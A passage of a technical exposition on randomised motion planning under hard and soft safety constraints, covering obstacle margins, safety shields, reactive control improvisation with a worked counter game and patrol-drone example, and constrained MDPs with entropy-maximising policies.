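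The usual fix is to enlarge every obstacle by the furthest distance the noise can carry the robot, and to keep the planned path clear of the enlarged obstacles. Suppose the noise in the corridor never exceeds 5 cm per step. If the robot corrects half of its deviation at each step, it can never be more than 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 cm off course, so a 10 cm margin is enough. If it makes no corrections, 100 steps of noise could in principle add up to 5 m, which is too large a margin for a corridor 2 m wide.

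Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, apply this idea to noise that engineers add on purpose to learn how an unfamiliar system responds. They cap the noise, treat it as part of the outside disturbance, and design a controller that keeps the system within its limits for every possible sequence of disturbances up to the combined size. In their example, the outside disturbance is at most 0.1 and the added noise at most 0.5, so the controller has to withstand about 0.6. They also computed the largest amount of noise for which such a controller exists, which shrinks as the limits on the system's state become tighter and grows as the model becomes more accurate.

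This guarantee requires the noise to have a maximum size, and noise drawn from a bell curve has none. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, point out that hard constraints are impossible to meet under such noise, and so require each constraint to hold with a stated probability at each step. Designers can cut off the tails of the curve when they add the noise themselves, but not when the noise comes from outside the planner, as gusts of wind do.

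A margin against unrecoverable states has to depend on speed. If noise can delay braking by a quarter of a second, the vehicle in the earlier example must start to brake at least 12.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, but only 3.75 m at 5 m/s. A margin does not prevent collisions caused by averaging, because the average of a left and a right path still runs into the enlarged obstacle.

### How margins close routes

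Every margin uses up free space. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) measures how a margin affects policies that learned to reach goals without hitting pillars. A reward for keeping clear of the pillars lengthened the average path from 0.48 m to between 0.57 and 0.59 m. The main version had no collisions at the pillar size used in training, but 5.7% of its runs didn't reach the goal, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the area. The cause of these failures is unknown.

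For a randomised planner, the more serious drawback of a margin is that it can remove whole routes. *Anytime Global Tensor Motion Planning* (2026) gives a way to count them. Two paths belong to the same class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle, and a class is δ-clear if it contains at least one path that stays at least a distance δ from every obstacle. A margin of δ removes every class that isn't δ-clear.

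Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to cross a line of obstacles with four gaps, which are 0.8, 1, 1.4 and 2 m wide.

| Margin on each side | Narrowest usable gap | Gaps left | Entropy of a uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 m | 4 | 2 bits |
| 15 cm | 0.9 m | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 30 cm | 1.2 m | 2 | 1 bit |
| 50 cm | 1.6 m | 1 | 0 bits |

Adding noise can therefore make the robot easier to ambush. Without noise, the robot can choose among four gaps. With enough noise to require a margin of 50 cm, it can safely use only the widest one. Its path varies a lot within that gap, but an opponent who waits there catches it every time.

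A designer can find the routes at risk by enlarging the obstacles on the map and checking which places remain connected. *Free Space of Rigid Objects* (2020) uses this test to detect narrow passages. If two positions are connected on the original map but not when paths must keep a clearance of δ, only a narrow passage joins them.

In crowded surroundings, a margin around obstacles may leave no route. *FlexPath* (2026) reports that enlarging the obstacles to guarantee a clearance of 2 left a path in only 54% of its test environments, and a clearance of 3 left one in only 13%. A learned planner that treated clearance as a preference still returned paths in the remaining environments, and these stayed further from obstacles than the paths it returned before it was adapted to this preference. But they could not keep the full clearance everywhere, so they are unsuitable where the clearance is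 a hard constraint.

### Cruder and tighter bounds

The required margin also depends on how much the designer knows about the noise. Suppose a robot may cross a given line with a probability of at most 1%. If the noise follows a bell curve, a margin of 2.3 standard deviations is enough. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the margin has to work for every distribution that shares them, which requires 9.9 standard deviations by Cantelli's inequality. For the corridor robot that corrects its course, with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, the two margins are 13 cm and 57 cm. In the example with four gaps, the 13 cm margin leaves three gaps open and the 57 cm margin leaves one.

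*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters in practice. Its planner doesn't know the distribution of the disturbances. It uses recorded runs to work out a set of distributions that contains the true one with high confidence, then requires each step of the plan to be safe enough under the worst distribution in the set.

The planner has two ways to check a step. The quick check draws a ball around the planned position, large enough to contain the robot with the required probability, and accepts the step if the ball touches no obstacle. The slow check computes the worst-case probability of a collision exactly. The best version of the planner tries the quick check first. If that fails, it runs the slow check with a probability based on how often the slow check has succeeded in similar places.

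The researchers compared these checks with two older planners that use only the mean and covariance of the disturbances. Each planner had 300 seconds to find a path through a narrow passage, and 100 attempts. The table shows how often they succeeded when the disturbances followed a bell curve.

| Width of passage | Mean and covariance only | Quick check | Quick and slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
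| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.18 | 0% | 0% | 97% |

More searching would not have helped the older planners. In the narrowest passage, the search based on the cruder bound had examined about 361,000 states after 60 seconds, none of them inside the passage. The planner with both checks examined only about 30,000 and found a way through. When Gracia and colleagues simulated the planned trajectories, between 99% and 100% succeeded, so the cruder bound had ruled out a usable passage. With disturbances that didn't follow a bell curve, the older planners already failed at a passage width of 0.5, where the new one always succeeded. At a width of 0.3, the new planner's success rate fell to 33%.

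The tighter bound takes longer to compute. In the passage of width 0.5, the older planners took about 0.4 seconds and the new one took 13 seconds, so the looser bound remains a sensible choice where there is plenty of room. The new planner also used 100 million samples to characterise the disturbances. A designer who adds noise on purpose already knows its distribution and can calculate the margin for that part of the uncertainty without any data.

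## Randomising among behaviours that are always safe

If a model has finitely many states, its designer doesn't need margins. They can work out which actions are safe in each state and let the planner choose randomly from only those, instead of adding noise to a safe plan. Every run then meets the hard constraint, whatever probabilities the planner uses.

### Working backwards from the bad states

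The designer treats everything outside the planner's control, such as wind, traffic or a hostile drone, as an opponent who may make any move that the model allows. The planner and the opponent take turns. The designer starts with the set of states that break the constraint, and then adds

- every state where it is the opponent's turn and at least one of their moves leads into the set, and
- every state where it is the planner's turn and all of its actions lead into the set.

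The designer repeats this until no more states can be added. The set then contains exactly the states from which the opponent can force a violation. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), the computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model. In the states outside the set, the opponent has no move that leads into it, and the planner has at least one action that stays out of it. The planner can therefore stay safe forever by choosing any such action at each turn.

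Fremont and Seshia use a small game as their running example. A counter starts at 0, and the planner and the opponent take turns to add 1, subtract 1 or leave it alone. The hard constraint is that the counter stays between −2 and 2. The counter could represent a robot's lane on a five-lane causeway, with the wind as the opponent.

If the planner leaves the counter at 2 or −2, the opponent can break the constraint on its next turn by moving the counter one step further from 0. The planner must therefore leave the counter at −1, 0 or 1 after each of its turns. From 0, it can make any of its three moves. From 1, it can subtract 1 or leave the counter alone, and from 2 it must subtract 1. A check that rejected only moves beyond 2 would let the planner go from 1 to 2, and the opponent could then push the counter over the limit.

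The computation finds unrecoverable states only if each state records enough about the situation, such as a car's speed as well as its position. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They prove that enforcing a limit on acceleration can require knowing the last two positions, and a limit on jerk the last three. On a road of 100 squares, there are 10,000 combinations of two positions and 1,000,000 of three. They reduce the work by discarding every combination that is already too fast before they consider acceleration.

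### Shields and permissive strategies

A shield uses the safe states to correct an agent while it runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, which checks whether the agent's chosen action is safe in the current state and, if not, replaces it with a safe one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this a post-shield and also describes pre-shields, which give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses.

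Both kinds can enforce the maximally permissive strategy, which allows every run that any safe strategy would allow. Cano and colleagues explain that such a shield blocks an action only when allowing it would make it impossible to guarantee safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which an adversary tries to catch a learning agent. One agent trained with a shield designed for the adversary's worst-case moves, and another trained without one. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low.

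A shield can leave an agent several safe actions to choose from, but it doesn't make the agent vary its choice. An agent that always proposes the same safe action is as predictable with a shield as without one. A shield can even reduce randomness, depending on how it replaces unsafe actions. Suppose an agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and C is unsafe. The shield that Heck and colleagues define for randomised agents rescales the other two probabilities, so the agent takes A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits. If the shield always replaces C with A instead, the agent takes A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the entropy is 0.88 bits.

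Even an agent that chooses uniformly among its safe actions can become predictable. Suppose such an agent plays the counter game against an opponent that always adds 1. Once the counter reaches 2, the agent's only safe move is to subtract 1, and the opponent then returns it to 2, so the agent repeats the same move forever. This loop begins immediately if the agent adds 1 on its first turn, which happens with probability 1/3. One particular run therefore has probability 1/3, however long the game lasts.

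Permissive strategies also exist for goals other than avoiding bad states, but there may be no single most permissive one. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz show this in *Permissive strategies* for parity games, a general class of games that includes goals such as eventually reaching a place. Suppose a courier robot must eventually return to the depot. A rule that lets it stay out for up to ten days is acceptable, and one that allows eleven days is more permissive. But a rule that allowed every finite delay, and judged each day's move as it came, would also let the robot stay out for ever. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) avoid this problem by assigning a penalty to each blocked move and minimising the average penalty per step.

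*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) shows how to compute a template that covers many winning strategies in the same worst-case time that the standard algorithms need to compute a single strategy. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) develops templates for games in which both sides move at once. As with shields, the planner decides whether to use the options that these methods preserve.

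### Making randomness a requirement

Reactive control improvisation, which Fremont and Seshia introduced in 2018, makes randomness part of the specification. Earlier versions of control improvisation had no opponent. In *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications*, Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues (2015) used an earlier version to switch the lights in a home on and off as its occupants might. Their hard constraint ruled out switching several appliances at the same moment, because this never happened in the recorded data, and their soft constraints limited power consumption.

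In the reactive version, the planner and an opponent alternate for a fixed number of moves, and a complete sequence of moves is a play. Let I be the set of plays that satisfy the hard constraint and A the subset of these that the designer prefers. The designer also chooses two numbers, ε and ρ. The planner must meet three requirements against every possible opponent:

- Hard constraint: Pr(I) = 1
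- Soft constraint: Pr(A) ≥ 1 − ε
- Randomness: Pr(π) ≤ ρ for every play π

The randomness requirement caps the probability of every trajectory. The cap must hold here even against an opponent who makes no random choices, so noise in the environment is not enough to meet it.

In Fremont and Seshia's counter game, each side moves twice, and the planner goes first. The preferred plays are those that end with the counter at 0 or above.

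### Width

A planner that must use several plays needs several to be available, but the opponent can rule some out. Fremont and Seshia define the width W(X) of a set of plays X as the largest number of plays in X that the planner can keep possible whatever the opponent does. These plays may differ depending on what the opponent does.

They compute it backwards from the end of the game:

- When the game is over, the width is 1 if the play belongs to X and 0 otherwise.
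- On the planner's turn, the width is the sum of the widths after each of its moves.
- On the opponent's turn, the width is the minimum of the widths after each of their moves.

The planner can give every move some probability, and plays that begin with different moves are different plays, so the numbers of plays after each of its moves are added together. The opponent will choose whichever move leaves the planner with the fewest plays. A width of zero means the opponent can force a violation before the game ends, so this computation also finds the lost states.

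The table shows the widths of the safe plays in the counter game. The game runs from right to left, so each column follows from the one before it.

| Counter | End of game | Before opponent's 2nd move | Before planner's 2nd move | Before opponent's 1st move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 or −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not reachable |

The planner's first move takes the counter to −1, 0 or 1, so the width of I is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

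The width of A is only 1. To be sure that the counter ends between 0 and 2, the planner must leave it at exactly 1 before the opponent's last move. It can guarantee this only by adding 1 on its first turn. If it leaves the counter at 0, the opponent can subtract 1, and the planner can then raise it no higher than 0.

### When a solution exists

Fremont and Seshia prove that a planner can meet all three requirements exactly when

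W(I) ≥ 1/ρ and W(A) ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ.

To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose a planner meets the requirements and has N safe plays against a given opponent. The probabilities of these plays add up to 1 and none exceeds ρ, so Nρ ≥ 1 and N ≥ 1/ρ. This holds for every opponent, so the width of I is at least 1/ρ. For example, a planner that may use each play at most 20% of the time needs at least five safe plays.

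The second condition follows in the same way. The preferred plays must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and each has probability at most ρ, so at least (1 − ε)/ρ preferred plays must be possible against every opponent.

With ε = ρ = 1/2, the counter game needs two safe plays and one preferred play. Its widths are 4 and 1, so a solution exists. If the designer lowers ρ to 1/3 and keeps ε at 1/2, the game still has enough safe plays, but it now needs 1.5 preferred ones. The opponent can leave the planner with a single preferred play, which would need a probability of 1/2, above the cap of 1/3. With ρ = 1/5 and ε = 4/5, one preferred play is enough, but the game needs five safe plays and has only four.

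The theorem also shows that the smallest ε the planner can achieve for a given cap is 1 − ρW(A), or zero if that is negative. The trade-off in the counter game is as follows.

| Cap on any play (ρ) | Smallest achievable ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Below 1/4 | No solution |

### Choosing the probabilities

If every safe play is equally good, the planner can choose each move with probability proportional to the width it leads to. In the counter game, it leaves the counter alone half the time, adds 1 a quarter of the time, and subtracts 1 a quarter of the time. No play then has a probability above 1/4, whereas choosing uniformly among safe moves can give one play a probability of 1/3.

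This difference grows with the length of the game. If each side moves k times, the recursion gives a width of k + 2, so the width over ten rounds is 12. The planner can then keep the probability of every play at or below 1/12, while the uniform choice still gives one play a probability of 1/3. To do this, the planner leaves the counter alone on its first turn ten times out of twelve, because the middle keeps the most options open. This makes its first move easier to guess than under a uniform choice, but the complete play harder to guess.

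The width is small because the opponent can push the counter towards a limit and hold it there. If the planner could rely on the opponent never touching the counter, there would be 28,821 safe plays over ten rounds.

When there is a soft constraint, the planner has to favour the preferred plays. Fremont and Seshia's algorithm gives each of them a weight α and each other safe play a weight β, where

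α = min(ρ, 1/W(A)) and β = (1 − αW(A)) / (W(I) − W(A)).

If A is empty, α is 0, and if every counted play is preferred, β is 0.

In the counter game with ε = ρ = 1/2, α is 1/2 and β is (1 − 1/2)/3 = 1/6. The planner adds up the weights of the plays that follow each first move.

| First move | Preferred plays | Other safe plays | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 2 | 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 |
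| Subtract 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |

If the planner leaves the counter at 0 and the opponent does the same, the planner has three safe moves, although the algorithm relied on only two plays from this point. The planner ignores one move, say subtracting 1, and chooses between the other two by coin toss. Each resulting play has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

### Why the planner must sometimes ignore options

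A planner may have to ignore some safe options, because using all of them can break the soft constraint. Fremont and Seshia show this with a game, pictured here as a courier robot's trip. The robot first goes either to a bridge or straight to a square. At the bridge, a traffic controller sends it either down a lane, which is a preferred route, or to the square. From the square, the robot can take either a preferred route or one that is safe but not preferred.

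The square offers two safe routes. The bridge guarantees only one, because the controller may choose the lane. The safe routes therefore have width 3, and the preferred ones have width 2. With ε = ρ = 1/3, the theorem requires widths of 3 and 2, so a solution exists. The robot goes to the bridge with probability 1/3 and straight to the square with probability 2/3, where it chooses between the two routes with equal probability.

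Suppose the controller sends the robot from the bridge to the square. If the robot tosses a coin there as well, it takes a preferred route only half the time, but the soft constraint requires two thirds. So when it arrives from the bridge, it must never take the route that is safe but not preferred. It then takes a preferred route with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

The robot has to remember how it reached the square. If it took the preferred road from there with the same probability q however it had arrived, q would have to be at least 2/3 to satisfy the soft constraint against this controller. The robot can go to the bridge at most a third of the time, because otherwise a controller who always chose the lane would push the route by the bridge and the lane above the cap. It therefore goes straight to the square at least 2/3 of the time. The route straight to the square and then along the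 preferred road would have a probability of at least 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is above the cap.

Against a milder opponent, a planner designed for the worst one may get fewer preferred plays, or less variety, than a planner designed for that milder opponent. Fremont and Seshia prove that, in general, no single policy achieves the smallest possible ε, or the smallest possible ρ, against every opponent.

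### A patrolling drone

Fremont and Seshia tested the method on a simulated drone that patrols a 7 by 7 grid near another, possibly hostile, drone. The hard constraint is that the patrolling drone must visit four sites within 30 moves without a collision, assuming the other drone can't enter five central squares. The soft constraint is that, with probability at least 3/4, the patrolling drone visits no site twice.

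The smallest achievable ρ was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so by the theorem at least 450 billion safe plays remain possible whatever the other drone does. The researchers passed the routes to an autopilot in a flight simulator and ran the patrol four times against a drone that chased it and four times against one that flew in a loop, with no collisions. These runs show that an autopilot can fly the routes, but eight are too few to establish safety, which rests on the proof.

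The tiny cap applies to exact sequences of moves, and many of these differ by only a square or two. An ambusher who waits at one of the four sites still knows that the drone will come there within 30 moves, because the hard constraint requires it. In another demonstration that Fremont describes, a drone must visit five locations and recharge after at most three of them. The rules concern the order of the stops, and the smallest achievable cap was about 1 in 2,000. The two caps differ so much partly because one applies to sequences of individual grid moves and the other to sequences of stops, so comparing them doesn't show which drone is harder to ambush.

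### How hard the computation is

The running time depends on how the designer writes the constraints. The easiest case is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a play one move at a time, changes state with each move, and accepts or rejects the play at the end. The width then depends only on the automaton's state and the number of moves so far, so the algorithm can run in polynomial time by filling in one table backwards, as in the counter game. For the patrol drone's hard constraint, an automaton has to track both drones' positions and which sites the patrol has visited, which gives at most 49 × 49 × 2⁴, or about 38,000, combinations.

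Designers often prefer to write constraints in a temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always avoid the river and eventually reach the depot". Fremont and Seshia prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard for these constraints. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no polynomial-time method is known for it. Their general algorithm needs only polynomial memory but may take very long, and they don't expect it to be practical without further work.

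These cases are hard even without the randomness requirement, because finding a single strategy that satisfies a temporal-logic constraint within a fixed number of moves is already PSPACE-hard. For every type of constraint studied, finding the most random safe planner falls into the same broad class of difficulty as finding any safe planner. But automata can become very large when a designer combines many simple rules. Ten rules that each require the automaton to remember one yes-or-no fact can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

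### Adding costs and labels

Capping the probability of each individual play doesn't guarantee variety in what matters to the opponent. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives the example of a patrol robot that can go through either of two rooms. There are a million paths through the first room and a thousand through the second. If all the paths are equally likely, the robot enters the first room 99.9% of the time, and an intruder who only needs to know the room can predict it almost perfectly.

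In their extension, the designer gives each path a label, such as the room it passes through, and sets a minimum and a maximum probability for each label. The designer can also set probability limits for each path within a label, and a limit on expected cost. This version has no opponent, and Gittis and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

To find the lowest-cost distribution within the limits, the method gives every path its minimum probability, then raises the probabilities of the lowest-cost paths towards their maximum until the total reaches 1. In the toy example, one label has four options with costs of 1, 2, 4 and 7, each of which must have a probability between 10% and 50%. The method assigns them 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, for an average cost of 2.2. The lowest average cost for the other label is 4.1. If each label must have a probability of at least 20%, the lowest-cost mixture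 uses the first label 80% of the time and has an average cost of 2.58. To reach an average of 2.5, a designer would have to relax one of the limits.

Gittis and colleagues tested the method on a delivery robot in a 6 by 6 grid with three charging stations. Without labels, the robot always charged at the station near the main road, and its routes had an average cost of 8.7. They then required it to use each station between 30% and 40% of the time, and maximised entropy within these limits. The robot spread its visits almost evenly over the stations, but the average cost rose to 21.4.

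The exact algorithm took more than seven hours to build this planner on a 64-core machine, but drawing a route from it then took less than a millisecond. On a 7 by 7 grid with a wider range of costs, the automata approached 10 billion states and the exact algorithm didn't finish within 24 hours. A version that estimates the number of paths instead of counting them did finish, but with looser caps on each path's probability. Even at its tightest setting, a path meant to have a probability of at most 0.001% could have up to 0.1%. Neither version finished on an 8 by 8 grid within a day.

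### Where the guarantee ends

Reactive control improvisation covers a fixed number of moves, because a cap on the probability of each play would be meaningless if plays could continue forever. Fremont and Seshia suggest that a robot with an endless task can plan for a limited period and then replan.

The designer then has to make sure that each period ends in a state from which the planner can stay safe, since a play may satisfy the constraint on the last move of one period and break it on the first move of the next. The planner can also lose the ability to vary its moves from one period to the next. In the counter game, an opponent who always adds 1 may leave the counter at 2 when the next period begins. The width from there is 1, however long that period is, so the planner has no safe way to vary its moves against the same opponent.

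The method also needs a world divided into finitely many states and actions. The proof for the patrol drone covers only its moves between squares, so the drone could still collide if its autopilot failed to keep it in its square. *Synthesis of Infinite-State Systems with Random Behavior* (2020) presents a method that handles infinitely many states but doesn't guarantee how random the result will be.

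The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If the other drone can enter the central squares after all, the patrol drone may have no safe move left. The designer can allow the opponent more moves as a precaution, but each extra move can reduce the width, and therefore how random the planner can be. Treating wind as an opponent is also pessimistic, because it gives an unlikely series of gusts the same importance as a likely one. Entropy-guided control improvisation, a later variant, can use the probabilities of such events instead.

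## Allowing a small probability of failure

About 2% of the courier robot's trips along route C end in a crash, so a designer who treats "never crash" as a hard constraint has to ban that route. The robot then chooses randomly between A and B with equal probability, and the opponent catches it half the time. A soft constraint could instead allow crashes on an average of 0.5% of all trips. The robot could then take route C with a probability of up to one quarter, because a quarter of 2% is 0.5%. Its best strategy is to use C that often and divide the other trips equally between A and B, so that the opponent catches it 37.5% of the time.

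| Average crash limit | Probabilities of A, B, C | Crashes per 1,000 trips | Catch rate | Entropy | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.7 | 33.3% | 1.58 bits | 11.7 minutes |
| 0.5% | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 | 5 | 37.5% | 1.56 bits | 11.4 minutes |
| 0 (route C banned) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 10.5 minutes |

Until all three routes are equally likely, each extra 0.1 percentage points of crash risk lowers the catch rate by 2.5 points. Leaving travel time aside, the extra risk is worthwhile only if a crash is less than 25 times as bad as an ambush. Entropy is a poor guide to this trade-off, because raising the crash risk from zero to 0.5% adds 0.56 bits, while raising it further to 0.67% adds only 0.02 bits but lowers the catch rate by another four points.

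The limit applies to a single trip, and over 200 trips the chance of at least one crash grows to 63%.

### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP extends the usual model with a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state and a limit d on the expected total cost of a run. The limit can also apply to the probability of an event. If a run has a total cost of 1 when it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, its expected total cost is the probability of a crash. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) recasts another common task, reaching a goal while avoiding hazards with a stated probability, as a constrained MDP.

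The standard way to solve a constrained MDP is to choose how often the planner should do each thing, and to work out the policy afterwards. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times in a run that the planner is in state s and takes action a. If every run eventually ends, the best policy comes from a linear programme:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(j, a) = α(j) + Σ P(s, a, j) x(s, a) for every state j,
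- Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here α(j) is the probability of starting in state j. The first condition makes the number of visits to j equal the number of runs that start there plus the number of arrivals from other states. The planner takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), where the sum is over all actions a′ available in s.

A limit on average risk can make randomising the best choice even without an opponent. Suppose a new path cuts the travel time on route C to 6 minutes but leaves the crash risk at 2%. Always taking C would be fastest, but it would break the 0.5% limit. Always taking A meets the limit and takes 10 minutes. If the robot takes C a quarter of the time and A otherwise, its crash risk is exactly 0.5% and its average travel time is 9 minutes. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) gives a starker example,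 in which a half-and-half policy earns 1/2 and the only deterministic policy that meets the constraint earns nothing.

This kind of randomness is usually slight. If a linear programme has a best solution, it has one with at most as many non-zero variables as constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. With n states, the visit equations allow n non-zero values of x, or one action per state. The cost limit allows one more, so the planner needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same counting argument for a risk-based objective. In the example with the faster route C, an opponent who always guesses "route A" is right 75% of the time, so a designer who wants protection from an opponent has to require randomness explicitly.

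Other designers want no randomness at all. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a self-driving car that changes lanes at random as an example of what to avoid. Finding the best deterministic policy under a limit that must hold on average is NP-hard, but the paper shows how to approximate it in polynomial time. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) reports that requiring a deterministic policy causes a negligible loss in most cases, but that many policies for tasks with no time limit did substantially worse.

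Randomising has no advantage if the limit must hold in every run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when the cost so far must never exceed the budget, some deterministic policy achieves at least as much reward as any randomised one. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains why this happens under a similar step-by-step limit. Mixing a forbidden action with a safe one improves the average, but the planner still violates the limit whenever it draws the forbidden action.

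### Safe on average, reckless on some trips

The courier that meets the 0.5% limit does so only on average over its random choices of route. When it chooses route C, its risk is 2%, four times the limit.

It could also average over conditions. If one day in ten is icy, a robot that never crashes on clear days can crash on 5% of its icy trips and still meet the limit. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes the same loophole, where a policy never breaks the constraint in easy scenarios but often breaks it in a hard one. Its remedy is to set a separate limit for each scenario, which requires the designer to list the scenarios in advance.

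Runs can also differ in how badly they break the rules. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of every 100 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the budget. They measure how bad the worst runs are with the conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs.

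Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of runs had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On one task, only the policies from constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept their average cost within the budget, at 19. But their worst runs averaged 139, and they hardly did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms. One of those three had a higher average cost, 47, but its worst runs averaged 110. Ranking policies by average cost can therefore favour the one with the worse bad runs. For these tests, Tetteh and Fleming switched off the policies' own randomness and changed the course layout for every run, so the costs of a planner that also randomises its actions could vary even more.

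Tightening the constraint didn't solve the problem on the navigation tasks. Four stronger types of constraint, some aimed directly at the worst runs, drove the return towards zero while the worst runs on the same task still had costs above about 130. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst runs within budget without ruining the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because runs that were both safe and successful were common in the running tasks but rare in the navigation tasks.

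For a single rare disaster, this measure gives no more information than the average. If the robot crashes on 0.5% of trips, its worst 10% of trips include all the crashes, so the crash rate among them is ten times the overall rate, or 5%. The measure is useful when costs vary in size.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that the expected future cost stay below a limit after every history that the policy can produce. Under a 0.5% limit in every state, the courier can't use route C at all, because its risk rises to 2% once it has turned on to C. The catch rate then goes back to 50%. A limit on the average may be enough for an operator who only has to pay for wrecked robots, but it would not satisfy a passenger who sees the robot turn towards the drop.

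Under such limits, the planner may need memory. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state. There, one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has no reward or cost. The limit on future cost is 0 in the first starting state and 1 everywhere else. A policy that depends only on the current state must never take the costly action, so it earns no reward. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take that action in the half of runs that start in the second state.

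Gan and Mandal's planner tracks two numbers, the expected remaining reward and the expected remaining cost, because remembering every possible history would be impractical. At each step it picks action probabilities and a new pair of numbers for each possible next state. It chooses them so that the immediate reward and cost, combined with the new pairs, average out to the current pair and the later limits are respected. Their algorithm computes such a policy in polynomial time, with a reward close to the best possible and only small violations of the limits. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard.

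### The price of randomness

Paruchuri and colleagues started from the same linear programme over visits, but changed the objective to maximising the policy's entropy and added a constraint that kept the reward above a minimum. They believed that no efficient method was guaranteed to solve the resulting problem, so they also developed a faster substitute called BRLP (binary search for randomisation linear programming).

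BRLP gives every action at least β times its probability under a very random reference policy, such as a uniform one. With four actions and β = 0.4, each action gets at least 10%, and the planner gives the remaining 60% to the best action. The algorithm searches for the β at which the expected reward equals the required minimum.

This is mathematically the same as replacing the planner's action with a uniformly random one on a fraction β of steps. The advantage over adding noise afterwards is that the planner accounts for the random actions when it chooses the others, so it might stay further from a cliff, for example. But the uniform draw still includes unsafe actions unless the designer removes them first.

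Paruchuri and colleagues report the reward and entropy for several values of β in one experiment. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the reward lost for each extra unit of entropy compared with the row above.

| β | Expected reward | Entropy | Reward lost per extra unit of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28.57 | 4.24 | |
| 0.4 | 25.57 | 6.82 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 22.84 | 8.69 | 1.46 |
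| 0.8 | 20.57 | 9.88 | 1.91 |

The first units of entropy reduce the reward least, because the planner can begin by mixing actions that are nearly as good as each other. In ten randomly generated models of drone flights, the planner could reach maximum entropy by giving up about half of the best possible reward. Maximising entropy directly gave about 10% more entropy than BRLP, but BRLP was about seven times as fast.

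Randomness lowers the reward more in a team that has to coordinate. In another experiment, two drones that can't communicate must both shoot at the same side of a road to destroy a landmine, and they incur a large penalty if they shoot at different sides. Over three steps, the team achieved an entropy of 1.06 when it had to keep 90% of the best reward, and 3.62 when it had to keep only 50%. Even at 50%, the team fell short of the maximum entropy, which single drones had reached.

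### The convex programme of Savas and colleagues

Savas and colleagues maximise the entropy of the trajectory instead of the entropy of the actions. Let ν(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, and η(s, t) the expected number of moves from s to t. Both follow directly from the visit counts x(s, a), since ν(s) = Σₐ x(s, a) and η(s, t) = Σₐ x(s, a) P(s, a, t). The ratio η(s, t)/ν(s) is the probability that the agent moves to t when it is in s, so the entropy of the trajectory is

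−Σ η(s, t) log₂(η(s, t)/ν(s)).

The programme maximises this quantity subject to the same visit equations. Two further constraints require the agent to complete its task with at least a given probability and cap the expected number of steps. For the courier, with a required success rate of 99.5% and enough time, the programme returns the mixture of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

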